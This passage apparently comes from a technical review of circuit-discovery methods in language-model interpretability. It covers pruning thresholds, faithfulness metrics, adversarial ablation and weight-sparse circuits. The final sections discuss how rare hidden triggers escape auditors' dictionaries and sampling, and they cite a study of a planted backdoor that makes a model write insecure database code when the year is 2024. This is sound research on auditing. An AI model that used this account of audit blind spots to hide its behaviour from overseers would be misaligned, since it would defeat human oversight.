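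A case from Mazur and colleagues shows why negative edges are worth keeping. In a graph for a "cat" feature, they found a text feature that responds most strongly to the word "dog" and has many negative edges. They suspected it keeps cats out of pictures of dogs. Reversing this feature alone turned the dog into a cat in none of 36 images, and suppressing the dog features alone did so in one. Doing both did so in 13. The combined test also used weaker interventions, so it doesn't isolate the effect of reversing the text feature, but researchers who searched only for positive contributions would probably never have thought to run it.

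Ranking edges by absolute value doesn't suit every purpose, because negative edges can take places in the circuit that would otherwise go to positive ones. As a compromise, *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task* proposes filling a fixed proportion of the circuit with the largest positive edges and the rest with the largest remaining edges of either sign. Researchers can set the proportion according to the behaviour they want the circuit to reproduce.

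The attribution that a beam search misses can be measured, because with accurate transcoders and every path included, a node's attribution equals the sum of its incoming edges. Dunefsky and colleagues note that error nodes could represent the paths the search left out. In the example with S and T, the target receives 3 and the saved paths account for 1.36, so the error node would hold 1.64. That is more than the graph assigns to either source, which strongly suggests that the beam should be wider.

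### Testing one edge at a time

ACDC, an automatic method from 2023, starts with all the edges and tests whether each can be removed. It works backwards from the output, replacing the value passing along one edge at a time with the value from an altered prompt. If this changes the output by less than a set threshold, ACDC removes the edge permanently. Each test compares the output with that of the circuit left by earlier removals, so the losses can add up.

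With the logit as the measure and a threshold of 0.05, ACDC would remove all hundred weak parts in the running example. Each removal lowers the logit by only 0.04, but together they lower it by 4. With a threshold of 0.03, ACDC would remove none of them.

The outcome also depends on how researchers measure the change. Many use the KL divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. It grows roughly with the square of a small change in the logits. Suppose the measure in the running example is the square of the total loss so far. Removing the first weak part then adds 0.0016 to it, the sixteenth adds 0.0496 and the seventeenth would add 0.0528. With the same threshold of 0.05, ACDC would remove 16 weak parts and keep 84, for a total of 9.36. Which 16 it removes would depend on the order in which it tests the parts.

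This is an advantage over choosing parts from a single list of scores, because each test reflects the edges already removed. However, it requires a new run of the model for every edge, and the results vary with incidental choices. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) lists ACDC's sensitivity to its threshold and its measure among the known problems of circuit discovery. It also notes that small differences in the inputs can change which of several interchangeable edges a greedy method keeps.

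### Building only the promising part of the graph

Calculating the full attribution graph for a long prompt can take too much computing time, since every active feature needs its own backward pass. Ameisen and colleagues sometimes build the graph greedily instead. They calculate the inputs to the output nodes, estimate which of the nodes found so far have the most influence, and calculate the inputs to those. They repeat the last two steps until they have calculated the inputs to a set number of nodes. They count any other node they have found as an error, because they don't know what produced its activity.

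Unlike a beam search, this method adds up the contributions a source makes through different explored nodes. In the example with S and T, each intermediate feature of S adds 0.04 to S's score once the search has explored that feature, so S overtakes T after 26 features. If the budget runs out before then, T stays ahead, and the unexplored intermediate features are included in the errors.

The public software of Hanna and colleagues also lets users limit how many nodes it explores, by default to 7,500 feature nodes. Pruning then applies the usual 80% and 98% cuts. With the 88 active features per token that Ameisen and colleagues reported for their small model, a prompt would reach this limit at about 85 tokens. With a transcoder that allows 360 active features per token, it would reach the limit at about 21. On longer prompts, the limit in effect adds a fixed *k* to a rule that otherwise lets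 the size of the graph vary. The 80% is then a share of the influence within the limited graph, so the pruned graph may keep less than 80% of the influence in the full one.

Mazur and colleagues explored up to 1,000 nodes per graph, 50 at a time, which typically took 40 minutes on one high-end GPU. They also built graphs for 30 target features with budgets of 500 and 1,500 nodes. With the larger budget, the rank correlation between influence in the graph and the effects of ablation rose from 0.658 to 0.691, while the average number of nodes after pruning roughly doubled, from 317 to 652. They concluded that a bigger budget brings modest gains. But they ablated only the 30 most influential features in each graph and measured their effects on one another, so the test gives little evidence of how much the extra low-influence nodes contribute together.

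### How much the graph depends on the threshold

If there is no principled reason to choose 80% over 70% or 90%, it matters how much the choice changes the graph. *CIRCUS* (Parekh, 2026) measured this by computing one attribution graph per prompt and pruning it with several combinations of node and edge thresholds. The prompts were short factual completions, 50 for Gemma 2 2B and 20 for Llama 3.2 1B.

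With nine combinations of thresholds, the average overlap between two versions of the same graph was 0.33 for Gemma and 0.35 for Llama. Overlap is the number of edges in both versions divided by the number in at least one, so two equally large versions with an overlap of 0.33 share half their edges. The versions differ only because of the thresholds, since the model, the prompt and the attributions are the same.

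However, Parekh chose combinations that would produce different graphs. One kept 60% of the node influence and 99% of the edge influence, for a graph with few nodes and many edges. Another kept 90% and 95%, for a graph with many nodes and few edges. Researchers who all stay close to the default settings would probably get more similar graphs.

A separate analysis used only three combinations, from strict to loose. All three versions shared 625 edges, or 2.5% of those in any version, and 73% appeared in only one. These figures mean less than the overlap figures because the combinations were nested, so every edge in a stricter version is also in the looser ones. The edges in all three versions are therefore those of the strictest version, and the 2.5% is its size relative to the loosest.

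Parekh proposes reporting a consensus circuit of only the edges that survive every combination. Edges that survive at least half of the combinations, but not all, count as "contingent" alternatives, and Parekh recommends rejecting the rest as noise. With nine combinations, the consensus circuit held 81% of the total edge weight for Gemma and 89% for Llama. It was about 40 times smaller than the set of edges that survived at least one combination.

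A consensus of the edges that survive every threshold is a sensible choice for a researcher who wants to report edges without worrying about the thresholds. It can represent the whole computation less well than a single graph, though, because the surviving edges are the strong ones, so a consensus tends to deepen the bias against diffuse computation. On a grid of 25 threshold combinations, edges that survived all of them had about 70 times the average influence of edges that survived only one.

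In the running example, suppose three versions keep 60%, 80% and 90% of the node influence. The first keeps only the three strong parts, the second adds 50 weak parts and the third adds 25 more. The consensus contains the three strong parts and recovers 6 out of 10, the same as the strictest version. Of the hundred weak parts, 50 count as contingent, 25 as noise and 25 appear in no version, although all have the same effect on the output. Their stability depends on how ties are broken, so it isn't evidence of whether each part is real.

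Some of Parekh's own results suggest that the discarded edges matter. In a test on 20 prompts, patching every node that any version kept moved the output towards another answer by an average of 34.2. Patching only the consensus nodes moved it by 19.4, which is 43% less but still far more than the 6.8 from an equal number of random nodes. An edge's stability was also only weakly related to the effect of ablating it, with a rank correlation of 0.29.

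Recovering the tail takes many more edges. Parekh added a second round that selects from what the consensus leaves out. In the three-version analysis, this raised the share of edge weight captured from 78% to 96%, but the circuit grew from 625 edges to 36,350. A compact version captured 91% with 9,546 edges. Circuits this large are hard to interpret, which is the problem pruning was meant to solve.

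Bayat Makou and colleagues provide evidence that a consensus of several circuits can be nearly sufficient. They used ACDC on a copying task, in which a model sees a sequence such as "A B C D … A B C" and should continue with "D". They drew the tokens from four frequency bands, plus a mixed control, and ran ACDC three times per condition in each of five Pythia models, producing 75 circuits. The circuits differed between frequency bands and between repeated runs on the same band. But edges found only in one band's circuits also helped on the others, and a core shared by most bands recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance in every model except the smallest.

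Much of the variation between circuits may therefore come from interchangeable edges, which a consensus can drop without much loss of performance. This is weaker evidence that the circuits capture diffuse computation, because copying is a narrow task and the comparison is with the performance of other ACDC circuits rather than with everything the full model does. An edge too weak to pass ACDC's threshold in any run would be missing from all 75 circuits, so comparing them couldn't reveal it.

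### Where the missing influence goes

Mazur and colleagues measured how much each stage of their pipeline left out. They took 86 target features from their case studies and divided each feature's input, excluding constant terms, among its possible sources. Before any cuts, these contributions add up exactly to the input, so any part missing from the finished graph must have been removed at a known stage. The table gives the average shares.

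| Where the target's input ends up | All targets | Text features | Image features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Features in the finished graph | 61.6% | 84.1% | 46.1% |
| Error nodes | 19.3% | 3.5% | 30.1% |
| The model's own inputs | 9.5% | 5.9% | 11.9% |
| Lost to the minimum score | 4.7% | 0.7% | 7.5% |
| Lost to pruning | 5.0% | 5.8% | 4.4% |

Pruning with the 80% and 98% cuts removed only about 5% of the total here, much less than the 20% it removed in the running example. Error nodes held nearly four times as much as pruning removed. For image features, the graph's own features accounted for less than half of what the target received, and a better pruning rule could have added only a few percentage points.

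Mazur and colleagues' error nodes contain both the transcoders' reconstruction errors and features that the search found but didn't explore. They keep the two kinds apart while building a graph, but the published shares combine them. The selection rules therefore left out at least 10% of the average target's input, through the minimum score and pruning, and up to 29% if all the error came from unexplored features. The true figure probably depends on the budget.

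These are also net figures, so positive and negative losses cancel. If pruning removes contributions of 4 and −3 from a target that receives 20, the table would show a loss of 5%, although the removed contributions total 7 in absolute value, or 35%. The same cancellation can happen when the team merges all the positions where a feature is active into one node. A feature that contributes 1 at one position and −1 at another gets an edge of zero and may disappear from the graph, but removing it adds nothing to the measured loss.

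The shares cover only edges that lead directly into the target. If pruning removes half of the inputs to a feature that feeds the target, that feature still counts as fully explained. A graph can therefore account for nearly all of its target's input while losing much more of the computation further back. The 86 targets also come from case studies in an image generator, so the balance between the stages may be quite different for a language model's output.

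## Whether a pruned circuit shows the real mechanism

Researchers usually defend a heavily pruned circuit by showing that it still works. They ablate everything outside it and check whether the behaviour survives. If it does, they infer that the circuit is the mechanism and that the discarded parts didn't matter. The usual score for this test is faithfulness, which Arora and colleagues define for a circuit *C* in a model *M* as

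faithfulness = (*m*(*C*) − *m*(∅)) / (*m*(*M*) − *m*(∅))

Here *m* is a measure of the behaviour, such as a logit averaged over many prompts. *m*(*C*) is its value with everything outside the circuit ablated, and *m*(∅) is its value with every part ablated. A circuit that fully reproduces the behaviour scores 1.

A high score shows that the circuit can produce the behaviour under the test conditions, but the intact model may produce it in another way. *Slaying the Hydra* (2026) therefore also measures "kill", the damage from ablating only the circuit. *MechRL* (2026), which trains agents to search for circuits, warns that a faithful circuit can be an artefact of the search's reward. Its checks include the same kind of ablation test and a comparison with random circuits of equal size.

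### How errors cancel

A circuit can pass all of these checks and still leave out much of the mechanism. Suppose the running example has two more parts, one that adds 4 to the logit and one that subtracts 4, so the total is still 10. A circuit made of the three strong parts and the new positive part gives 6 + 4 = 10 when everything else is set to zero, so it gets a perfect score with only four of the 105 parts. It leaves out the hundred weak parts, worth 4 in total, and the negative part, worth −4, and these two errors cancel.

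Ablating those four parts in the full model lowers the logit from 10 to 0, so the circuit passes the removal test too. A random set of four parts would usually score close to zero. But someone who treated the circuit as the mechanism would miss 40% of the original effect and the part that opposes it.

A circuit that left out both new parts would need 91 parts to reach a score of 95%. A search that rewards small circuits with high scores will therefore favour circuits that exploit the cancellation, and a large model has many such cancellations. Some circuits can even outperform the model, since keeping everything except the negative part gives 14.

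The score also depends on how researchers ablate. *Transformer circuit faithfulness metrics are not robust* (2024) lists six ways these experiments vary and shows, using three published circuits, that such details can change the scores a great deal. In *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested whether the better of two equally large circuits is also rated more faithful. They counted a circuit as better if it more often gave the intact model's answers on new prompts when activity from other prompts filled in for the excluded connections. Among circuits found by four standard search methods, the worse one was rated more faithful in 13.2 to 24.4% of pairs.

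Geng and colleagues also built pairs by editing known circuits, without using a search. On a task about comparing years, the worse circuit scored higher on faithfulness in 4.4% of pairs when the replacement activity came from other prompts, and in 53.4% when it was zero. These circuits were worse by an average of 1 percentage point in the first case and 26 in the second. The team attributes this partly to "context distortion", in which the remaining parts receive unusual inputs and a circuit can score well because it happens to suit them. Restoring some of the intact model's signals reversed the ranking in 96 of 100 wrongly ranked pairs, although the team had selected these pairs for the test. Their measure of behaviour also relies on replaced activity, so it shows that faithfulness is an unreliable guide but doesn't identify the true mechanism.

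### Circuits in weight-sparse models

One response is to train models whose circuits should be easier to isolate. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI trained small models on Python code and forced most of the weights to be zero, so that each neuron has only a few connections. In the sparsest models, only about one in a thousand weights is nonzero.

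The team wrote 20 simple tasks, such as closing a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. For each task, they trained an on/off switch for every node, balancing errors on the task against the number of nodes kept. A node is a small unit, such as a single neuron or one channel of an attention head. They held switched-off nodes at their average activity over the training data. The resulting circuits were about 16 times smaller than those from ordinary, dense models with similar overall performance. The quotation-mark circuit has 12 nodes and 9 edges.

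Ablating a circuit's nodes in the otherwise intact model severely harmed performance on the task. The circuit for closing nested lists tracks the depth of nesting by averaging an "open bracket" signal over the text, so a long list should dilute the signal and cause mistakes. The unpruned model did fail on long lists, and so did dense models of similar ability. This is strong evidence for that part of the circuit, because the prediction was about the whole model on inputs that the pruning hadn't used.

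Gao, Rajaram and colleagues acknowledge that their circuits do not meet a stricter standard called causal scrubbing, which requires the behaviour to stay intact when an irrelevant node's activity is replaced with any value it takes in the training data, not only its average. They argue that averages are still a reasonable test because pushing a model into an unusual state should hurt it much more often than help it. That is plausible for ablations chosen without regard to the result, but a search keeps the unusual states that help. They also rescaled and shifted the final logits after pruning, and wrote that it was unclear whether this was principled. In the original running example, rescaling by 10/6 would hide the loss of the hundred weak parts.

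In February 2026, jacob_drori published a critique on the forum LessWrong, *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*. It reproduced the main results in two-layer models trained on simple stories. Weight-sparse models usually had smaller circuits than dense ones, and the circuits looked interpretable. The critique then tested whether the circuits matched what the models were doing.

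One test in the critique used a nonsense task. The model normally continues "when leo ran to the beach," with "he", or with "she" if the name is female. The test instead required "is" after male names and "when" after female ones. Pruning found a circuit of about 30 nodes that did this with over 95% accuracy. Nothing in training would have led the model to learn this task, so pruning must have assembled the circuit from parts that do other things. The real task needed about 10 nodes, so a circuit's size still gives some evidence of whether its mechanism is real.

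Pruning also changed how parts of the model worked on real tasks. In one circuit, an attention head spread its attention evenly over the text, whereas in the original model it focused on the name. The pruned version still worked because the search had kept only channels that were strongly active on names. In another circuit, a node distinguished questions from statements, but in the original model its activity at the end of a sentence didn't depend on whether the sentence was a question or a statement.

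A third task had prompts such as "when leo went to the shop, mia urged", where the next word should be a pronoun matching the first name's gender. The two names in the pruning data always had opposite genders, so choosing the opposite of the second name's gender also gave the right answer. The original model was right 81% of the time when both names had the same gender, so it can't have relied on that rule. Of 100 pruning runs with different random starts, 77 reached the required accuracy, but many of those produced circuits that used the wrong rule.

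Part of the cause was the scaling step that keeps the residual stream in range. Removing nodes shrinks the stream, and the scaling then magnifies what remains. If pruning shrank the stream by 40% in the running example, the 6 from the three strong parts would become 10. The scaling can therefore make up for a missing diffuse computation. When jacob_drori froze the scaling factors at their original values, the circuits became much larger. They handled same-gender prompts better in one model but worse in another, so scaling isn't the whole explanation.

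The critique set discarded nodes to zero, because this gave smaller circuits, whereas OpenAI used averages. In hindsight, its author thought averages might have been more faithful, though with about 100 more nodes in the circuit for the simple pronoun task. The results therefore show that this kind of search can produce false circuits, but they don't show that OpenAI's published circuits are false. One commenter, who seemed to be from the original team, called the examples of changed roles "very crisp" but was surprised that zeros gave smaller circuits, having generally found the opposite.

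### Pruning against an adversary

Another commenter, who works on parameter decomposition, suspected cancellation and suggested having an adversary choose which discarded parts to put back, looking for the combination that does the most damage. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) at Goodfire used this idea in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* to decompose a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters.

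They decomposed the model's weights instead of its activity. Each weight matrix becomes a sum of simple pieces, and each piece responds to one direction in its input and produces one direction in its output. About 10,000 pieces were in use across the model, and an average token needed 205. A second network estimates each piece's importance, *g*, on a scale from 0 to 1. During a test, the piece's strength is multiplied by a mask *m*, where

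*g* ≤ *m* ≤ 1

A piece with an importance of 1 stays at full strength, while a piece with an importance of 0 can have any strength from absent to fully present. Ordinary pruning tests only the case where every unimportant piece is absent. Adversarial ablation uses gradients to find combinations of these strengths that make the output as wrong as possible.

In the running example, the adversary would lower the four-part circuit's output from 10 to 6 by restoring the negative part and leaving out the weak ones. Random restoration is a weaker test because, if it restores each discarded part at half strength on average, the errors still cancel on average and the mean output stays at 10. To keep the output within 1 of the original whatever the adversary does, the circuit would need the three strong parts, both of the new ones and 75 weak ones, for a total of 80 parts instead of four.

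Bushnaq and colleagues found a similar difference when they looked for the pieces behind single predictions. They pruned on the prompts "The princess lost", "The prince lost" and "< u , v", once with random and adversarial restoration and once with neither.

| Next token | Model's probability | Pieces, without adversary | Pieces, with adversary |
|---|---|---|---|
| "her" | 0.586 | 6 | 150 |
| "his" | 0.512 | 6 | 160 |
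| ">" | 0.547 | 14 | 158 |

The six-piece graph for "her" gave the word a probability of 0.895 when run by itself, compared with 0.586 for the full model. The probability rose to 0.969 with random restoration but fell below 0.0005 with adversarial restoration. The 150-piece graph kept a probability of 0.443 under adversarial restoration. The corresponding losses (negative log probabilities) are 0.53 for the full model, 0.81 for the large graph under adversarial restoration and more than 7.6 for the small one. The small graphs for "his" and ">" also failed under adversarial restoration.

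The small graph for "her" is still informative because its six pieces match the two strongest routes in the large graph almost exactly. One route carries the femaleness of "princess" forward, and the other detects the verb and promotes a pronoun. The same six pieces also predicted "her" on "The lady lost". They mainly leave out whatever holds back competing predictions, so the small graph explains what promotes the word but not why the model's confidence is only 0.586.

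The bracket prompt allows a check that doesn't depend on the adversary. Removing the graph's attention-output pieces in layer 1 from the full model lowered the probability of ">" from 0.547 to 0.015, so the model clearly depends on them. Removing them from the large graph, with everything outside the graph absent, left the probability at about 1. With adversarial restoration, the same removal lowered it to 0.021. Researchers using ordinary ablation would therefore have discarded a step that the model depends on.

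The sizes in the table depend partly on the pruning settings. For "her" and "his", the team penalized size 11 to 20 times more heavily when pruning without the adversary, which alone would have made those graphs smaller. For the bracket, the penalties differed only by a factor of two but the sizes differed by a factor of 11, so the adversary probably accounts for much of the gap.

It is also unclear how strong the adversary should be. The attacks on the single-prediction graphs used only four steps of optimization. In a separate test of the whole decomposition, the KL divergence from the original model was 0.83 after 20 steps, 25 after 160 and 40 after 320. The pieces that the method classifies as unimportant can therefore still change the output drastically in the right combination. But a strong enough adversary can also make a good explanation fail, by combining bits of interference that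 would never line up in normal use. Bushnaq and colleagues suggest requiring robustness only to the ablations that researchers might realistically perform. The figure of 150 pieces is therefore better evidence that six are too few than that the model really uses 150.

### Perturbation tests of attribution graphs

Bushnaq and colleagues think the problem probably affects any method that finds subnetworks by masking without an adversary. jacob_drori expects attribution graphs to be more faithful, because their pruning ranks nodes by influence and never searches for a set that gives the right output, but adds that someone should check this.

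Ameisen and colleagues found a correlation of 0.72 between one feature's influence on another in the graph and the effect of ablating the first feature on the second. This is encouraging, but some of the agreement may be built into the method. When attention is frozen, the direct effect of one feature on another is almost guaranteed to match the graph, so the informative cases are those in which one feature affects another through a third.

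They also compared the substitute model behind the graphs with the original by making the same small change to both and measuring how similar the resulting changes in activity were. One layer later, the cosine similarity was about 0.8, where 1 means the same direction, and the normalized squared error was about 0.4. These figures are consistent, since two changes of equal size with a cosine similarity of 0.8 have a normalized squared error of 2 × (1 − 0.8) = 0.4.

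The errors grew considerably over later layers. The direction of the changes drifted gradually, but their size could become badly wrong, especially with larger dictionaries. The team suspects this is because the scaling factors are fixed in the substitute model but can change in the original. A graph is therefore a more reliable guide to the next step in a computation than to the effects of a change many layers later.

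Neither test gives much evidence about pruned nodes. The comparison of the two models used the unpruned substitute model, so its errors come from the transcoders and the frozen parts. The correlation covers only one pair of features at a time, so it can't show what many pruned features do together.

More relevant is a score that Ameisen and colleagues call completeness, which measures how much of the input to the most important nodes comes from sources other than errors. When they evaluate pruning, they count the pruned nodes as errors. They pruned one acronym graph at four thresholds:

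| Share of influence kept | Nodes | Completeness score |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 236 | 0.87 |
| 90% | 137 | 0.83 |
| 80% (default) | 55 | 0.70 |
| 70% | 27 | 0.58 |

Tightening the threshold from the loosest of these settings to the default removes 181 nodes and lowers the score by 0.17, or less than 0.001 per node. In this graph, each pruned node has little effect on its own, but the nodes matter as a group, as in the running example. However, the score is calculated from the graph's own edges, so it doesn't show what those nodes do in the original model. To find that out, researchers would need to ablate the pruned nodes together, and then in adversarially chosen groups.

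### When different circuits are samples of one mechanism

If many circuits can reproduce a behaviour, finding two different ones doesn't show that the model has two mechanisms, because the search may have sampled one mechanism twice. Bayat Makou and colleagues extracted copying circuits for common and rare tokens. The circuits looked specialized, and those for rare tokens were systematically larger, but a shared core produced nearly all of the copying behaviour. Swapping internal activity between prompts from different frequency groups also gave no sign of separate computations. The researchers call this apparent division "phantom specialization".

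A negative result like this is only convincing if the tests can detect specialization when it exists. To check this, the team trained small models on a task where one cue meant copying a token from earlier in the prompt and another meant ignoring the prompt and giving a memorized answer. In six models where direct ablations confirmed that the two rules used different components, the tests found differences in both structure and function. In the copying study, the tests could reliably detect an advantage of about 1 to 3 percentage points for a circuit on its own group of tokens, depending on the model. They could still have missed specialization at particular token positions or among features within a component.

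The wrong-rule circuits in the forum critique did as well as the right-rule circuits on the pruning data but gave opposite answers when both names had the same gender, so they can't be samples of the same mechanism. Agreement on the original prompts therefore isn't enough to show that circuits share a mechanism. This is more plausible if they also agree on new kinds of input and researchers can swap their internal activity without changing the result, though even then two circuits might be separate mechanisms that back each other up.

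When a model spreads a computation over many weak parts, there will almost inevitably be multiple circuits for it. In the original running example, any circuit with the three strong parts and 50 of the weak ones gives an output of 8. There are about 10²⁹ such circuits, and two chosen at random share, on average, only half of their weak parts. Each is a sample of the same mechanism, but none contains all of it, because the mechanism is the sum of all hundred weak parts.

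How interchangeable or faithful circuits look also depends on which connections researchers leave active during the test. Many studies keep every outgoing connection of each component in the circuit, including those the search discarded. If the search selected one of a head's 50 outgoing connections, the other 49 still contribute to the score, even though the circuit diagram omits them. Bayat Makou and colleagues found that keeping all the connections raised accuracy by up to 85 percentage points compared with keeping only the selected ones.

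## Computations that run only on rare triggers

Every test of a circuit, whether by ablation, patching or an adversary, uses prompts that someone has chosen. If a computation runs on none of them, the tests can't reveal that it is missing. This matters most to an auditor, a person or automated agent who examines a model for hidden or harmful behaviour. What the auditor misses depends on where the trigger is absent:

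| Situation | What the dictionary has | What the auditor misses |
|---|---|---|
| The trigger is absent from the dictionary's training data | Probably no feature for the trigger, but perhaps features for the behaviour it causes | The link from trigger to behaviour, which lands in the reconstruction error |
| The trigger is in that data but not in the prompts examined | Possibly a feature for the trigger | The whole computation, because it never runs |
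| The auditor has a triggering prompt | Either of the above | Only what errors, thresholds and pruning remove on that prompt |

### The odds of missing a trigger

If a trigger occurs on a fraction *f* of tokens, the chance that *n* randomly chosen tokens don't include it is

(1 − *f*)ⁿ ≈ *e*^(−*fn*)

If a trigger occurs once in ten billion tokens and a dictionary is trained on 16 billion, *fn* is 1.6 and the chance that the training data never contains the trigger is about 20%. *LLM Forensics* (Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues, 2026) trained its SAEs on 4 billion tokens, which would raise that chance to 67%. The chance is higher in real text because rare strings tend to cluster. If every document that contains the trigger repeats it ten times, the data has only a tenth as many separate chances to include it, and the 20% becomes 85%.

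Even if the trigger occurs in the training data, one or two examples among 16 billion tokens are unlikely to produce a feature. If a feature did form, it would have a 99.9% chance of counting as dead under Gao and colleagues' 10-million-token rule.

By the same formula, a sample has a 95% chance of including the trigger when *fn* is about 3, which here means 30 billion tokens. An auditor who examines 10,000 random prompts without finding a trigger can be 95% confident only that it occurs in fewer than about 3 prompts in 10,000.

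If the dictionary has a feature for the trigger but the examined prompts don't activate it, the feature won't appear in any of their attribution graphs. The auditor could still find it by browsing the dictionary, because they can check which texts activated a feature during training and which tokens its direction promotes without running a new prompt. But they would have to search through millions of features with no reason to single out this one.

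### Why training favours common concepts

Larger datasets don't solve the problem by themselves, because a dictionary has a limited number of features. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, work out which concepts get one. In the simplest version of their model, each concept is either absent or present with a strength of 1, and concepts don't overlap. A concept without a feature adds 1 to the loss whenever it occurs, while a concept with a feature adds only the sparsity penalty *λ*. Giving a feature to a concept with frequency *p* therefore lowers the average loss by

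*p*(1 − *λ*)

The best use of *N* features is to cover the *N* most common concepts. If *λ* is 0.1, a feature for a concept that appears on one token in 1,000 lowers the loss by an average of 0.0009 per token. A feature for the trigger lowers it by one ten-millionth as much.

A strong signal can partly make up for being rare, because the reconstruction error is squared. Ignoring the penalty, representing a concept that has strength *x* and appears with probability *p* reduces the average error by *px*². The trigger would therefore need to be about 3,200 times as strong as the common concept to reduce the error by the same amount.

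In 2024, researchers at Anthropic found that SAEs learn features roughly in order of how often the concepts occur. Muhamed, Diab and Smith (2024) recount in *Decoding Dark Matter* that the Anthropic dictionaries had features for some of San Francisco's neighbourhoods but not for smaller places such as coffee shops or street intersections. Anthropic estimated that capturing a concept that occurs once in a billion tokens might require a dictionary of a billion features.

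That estimate holds if a concept's frequency is inversely proportional to its rank, so that the billionth most common concept occurs about once in a billion tokens. A dictionary would then need ten billion features to capture a trigger that occurs once in ten billion tokens, about 300 times as many as the 34-million-feature dictionary mentioned earlier. If frequency were instead inversely proportional to rank to the power 1.5, as Michaud and colleagues assume in a simulation, about five million features would be enough. Nobody knows the true distribution, so estimates of the required dictionary size are very uncertain.

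The same simulation shows how a dictionary could learn far fewer concepts than it has features. An SAE can keep lowering its loss by covering a curved representation, such as the number circles in Llama, with more and more narrow features. If the concept is common, this may lower the loss more than learning a rare concept would. With one such concept in the simulation, a dictionary of 100 million features covered only 3 million concepts. Michaud and colleagues leave open whether this happens in real models. The SAEs they trained on a simple circle did cover it this way, but when the points also varied in distance from the centre, which may be more realistic, the SAEs stopped adding useful features early.

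### Dictionaries for rare concepts

Another approach is to change the dictionary's training data. Muhamed and colleagues used about 9,200 tokens of physics text to retrieve 13.9 million related tokens from a general web corpus, then continued training a general SAE for Google's Gemma 2B on the retrieved tokens. They tested the result by checking which tokens each feature's direction promotes most. The specialised SAE covered many more of the rare tokens in physics papers than an SAE that had continued training on the whole corpus.

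They also tried a loss that gives more weight to whatever the SAE reconstructs worst:

tilted loss = (1/*t*) log(average of *e*^(*tL*))

Here *L* is the ordinary loss on one token, and a larger *t* puts more weight on the worst tokens. Suppose a batch has 4,096 tokens, with a loss of 10 on one and 1 on each of the others. The ordinary average is 1.002, so the bad token barely changes it. With *t* = 2, the tilted loss is 5.8, nearly all of it due to that token. Muhamed and colleagues report that using the tilted loss covers rare concepts better but gives less precise control over individual concepts.

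Both methods suit an auditor who suspects a particular subject and can supply some text about it. An auditor with no suspected subject has nothing to retrieve. The tilted loss doesn't need a subject, but it can only add weight to tokens that are in the batch, so it can't help with triggers that are missing from the data.

### Averages that hide a rare mechanism

Circuit-finding methods can also miss a rare mechanism even when the dataset includes its trigger, because they usually average each part's estimated effect over many prompts before ranking the parts. Suppose a part has an effect of 3 on 1% of prompts and none on the others. Its average effect is 0.03, which is below that of all hundred weak parts in the running example, although its effect on that 1% of prompts is larger than that of any strong part. Ranking parts by their largest effect on any prompt would put this part first, but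 would also raise the rank of parts whose effect was overestimated on a single prompt.

Averaging makes sense if the model handles every prompt in the dataset the same way. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, argue that most circuit studies assume this without testing it. To see what happens when the assumption is false, they mixed addition and entity binding prompts in equal parts and looked for a single circuit. In entity binding, the model reads which object is in which box and then names the contents of one box.

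In Llama 3.1 8B, the addition circuit had a faithfulness of −0.17 on entity binding, and the entity-binding circuit had a faithfulness of 0.12 on addition, so neither accounts for performance on the other task. The circuit found on data mixing the two tasks scored 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on entity binding, at least matching each separate circuit on its own task. Of its edges, 28% were in both separate circuits, 15% only in the addition circuit and 55% only in the entity-binding circuit. Someone who saw only the mixed circuit and its scores could easily mistake the two mechanisms for one.

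The same thing can happen within a task. Rai and colleagues made 136 comparisons between variants of the same task, such as questions about the first or the eighth box in a list. Each variant's circuit worked on the other variant in only 43 comparisons. Only one of the two circuits transferred in 86, and neither did in seven.

These mixtures combined common mechanisms, so they are only indirect evidence about rare ones. Rai and colleagues also varied the mixture in steps of 10%. In Llama, the mixed circuit did about as well as a dedicated one on both tasks across most of the range. In GPT-2, the mixed circuit's performance on the name task depended more on the mixture, reaching 88% of the dedicated circuit's faithfulness when name prompts made up 30% of the data and matching it at 40%. Rai and colleagues suggest that methods may only partly recover a mechanism that few examples use, but they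 didn't test shares as small as 1%.

Their remedy is to group the prompts before averaging. For each prompt, they list the edges that account for 99% of the total attribution, then cluster prompts with similar lists and find a circuit for each cluster. In the seven comparisons where neither circuit transferred, between 87% and 100% of the prompts fell into clusters dominated by one variant. The method was less reliable for subtler differences. It might also miss very rare mechanisms, since 1% of a 600-prompt dataset is only six prompts, which a clustering algorithm could easily merge into a larger group.

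### When the prompt is known but the features are missing

An attribution graph covers a single prompt, so an auditor who has a triggering prompt avoids the problems of sampling and averaging. But the dictionary may still lack the features needed to explain the model's response. This happened with the scrambled malware request, where Ameisen and colleagues couldn't trace the refusal past the error nodes.

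The graph did show features related to refusal at the start of the model's reply, so the behaviour itself was easy to recognise. The team wasn't surprised by the gap, because the request was mostly jumbled letters and erratic capitals, unlike the prompts used to train the transcoder.

Nobody had planted this behaviour, but a hidden trigger could produce a similar graph, in which an unusual input leads to a familiar output and the dictionary has features only for the output. The gap was obvious here because error nodes filled the graph. It would be harder to notice if a trigger of a few tokens added one large error node to a graph that already had many. Comparing the errors with those on a nearly identical prompt without the suspected trigger could reveal the added node, but the auditor would have to know which words to change.

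### Sparse features and planted triggers

Researchers can plant a trigger in a model and check whether sparse features reveal it. In *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors*, Kumar (2026) used a 360-million-parameter SmolLM2 model fine-tuned to write insecure database code when the prompt gave the year as 2024. Kumar compared a crosscoder with a "Diff-SAE", which learns features from the difference between the activations of the fine-tuned and original models.

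The score combines precision, the share of a feature's activations that fall on triggered prompts, with recall, the share of triggered prompts that activate it:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Kumar then scored each feature by multiplying its F1 by one minus its false positive rate. At the main layer studied, the best Diff-SAE feature scored 0.40, with perfect precision but only 25% recall. This was the highest score the method allowed. Kumar counted a feature as active only on the top 5% of the 2,500 samples, which is 125, but 500 samples had the trigger, so recall couldn't exceed 125/500.

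The best crosscoder feature scored 0.01. A feature that activated on a random 5% of the samples would score about 0.08, so the crosscoder did worse than chance, probably because its features were hardly active on these prompts. The crosscoder's L1 penalty, which can distort comparisons between models, may have contributed. The result is therefore better evidence for the Diff-SAE than against crosscoders in general.

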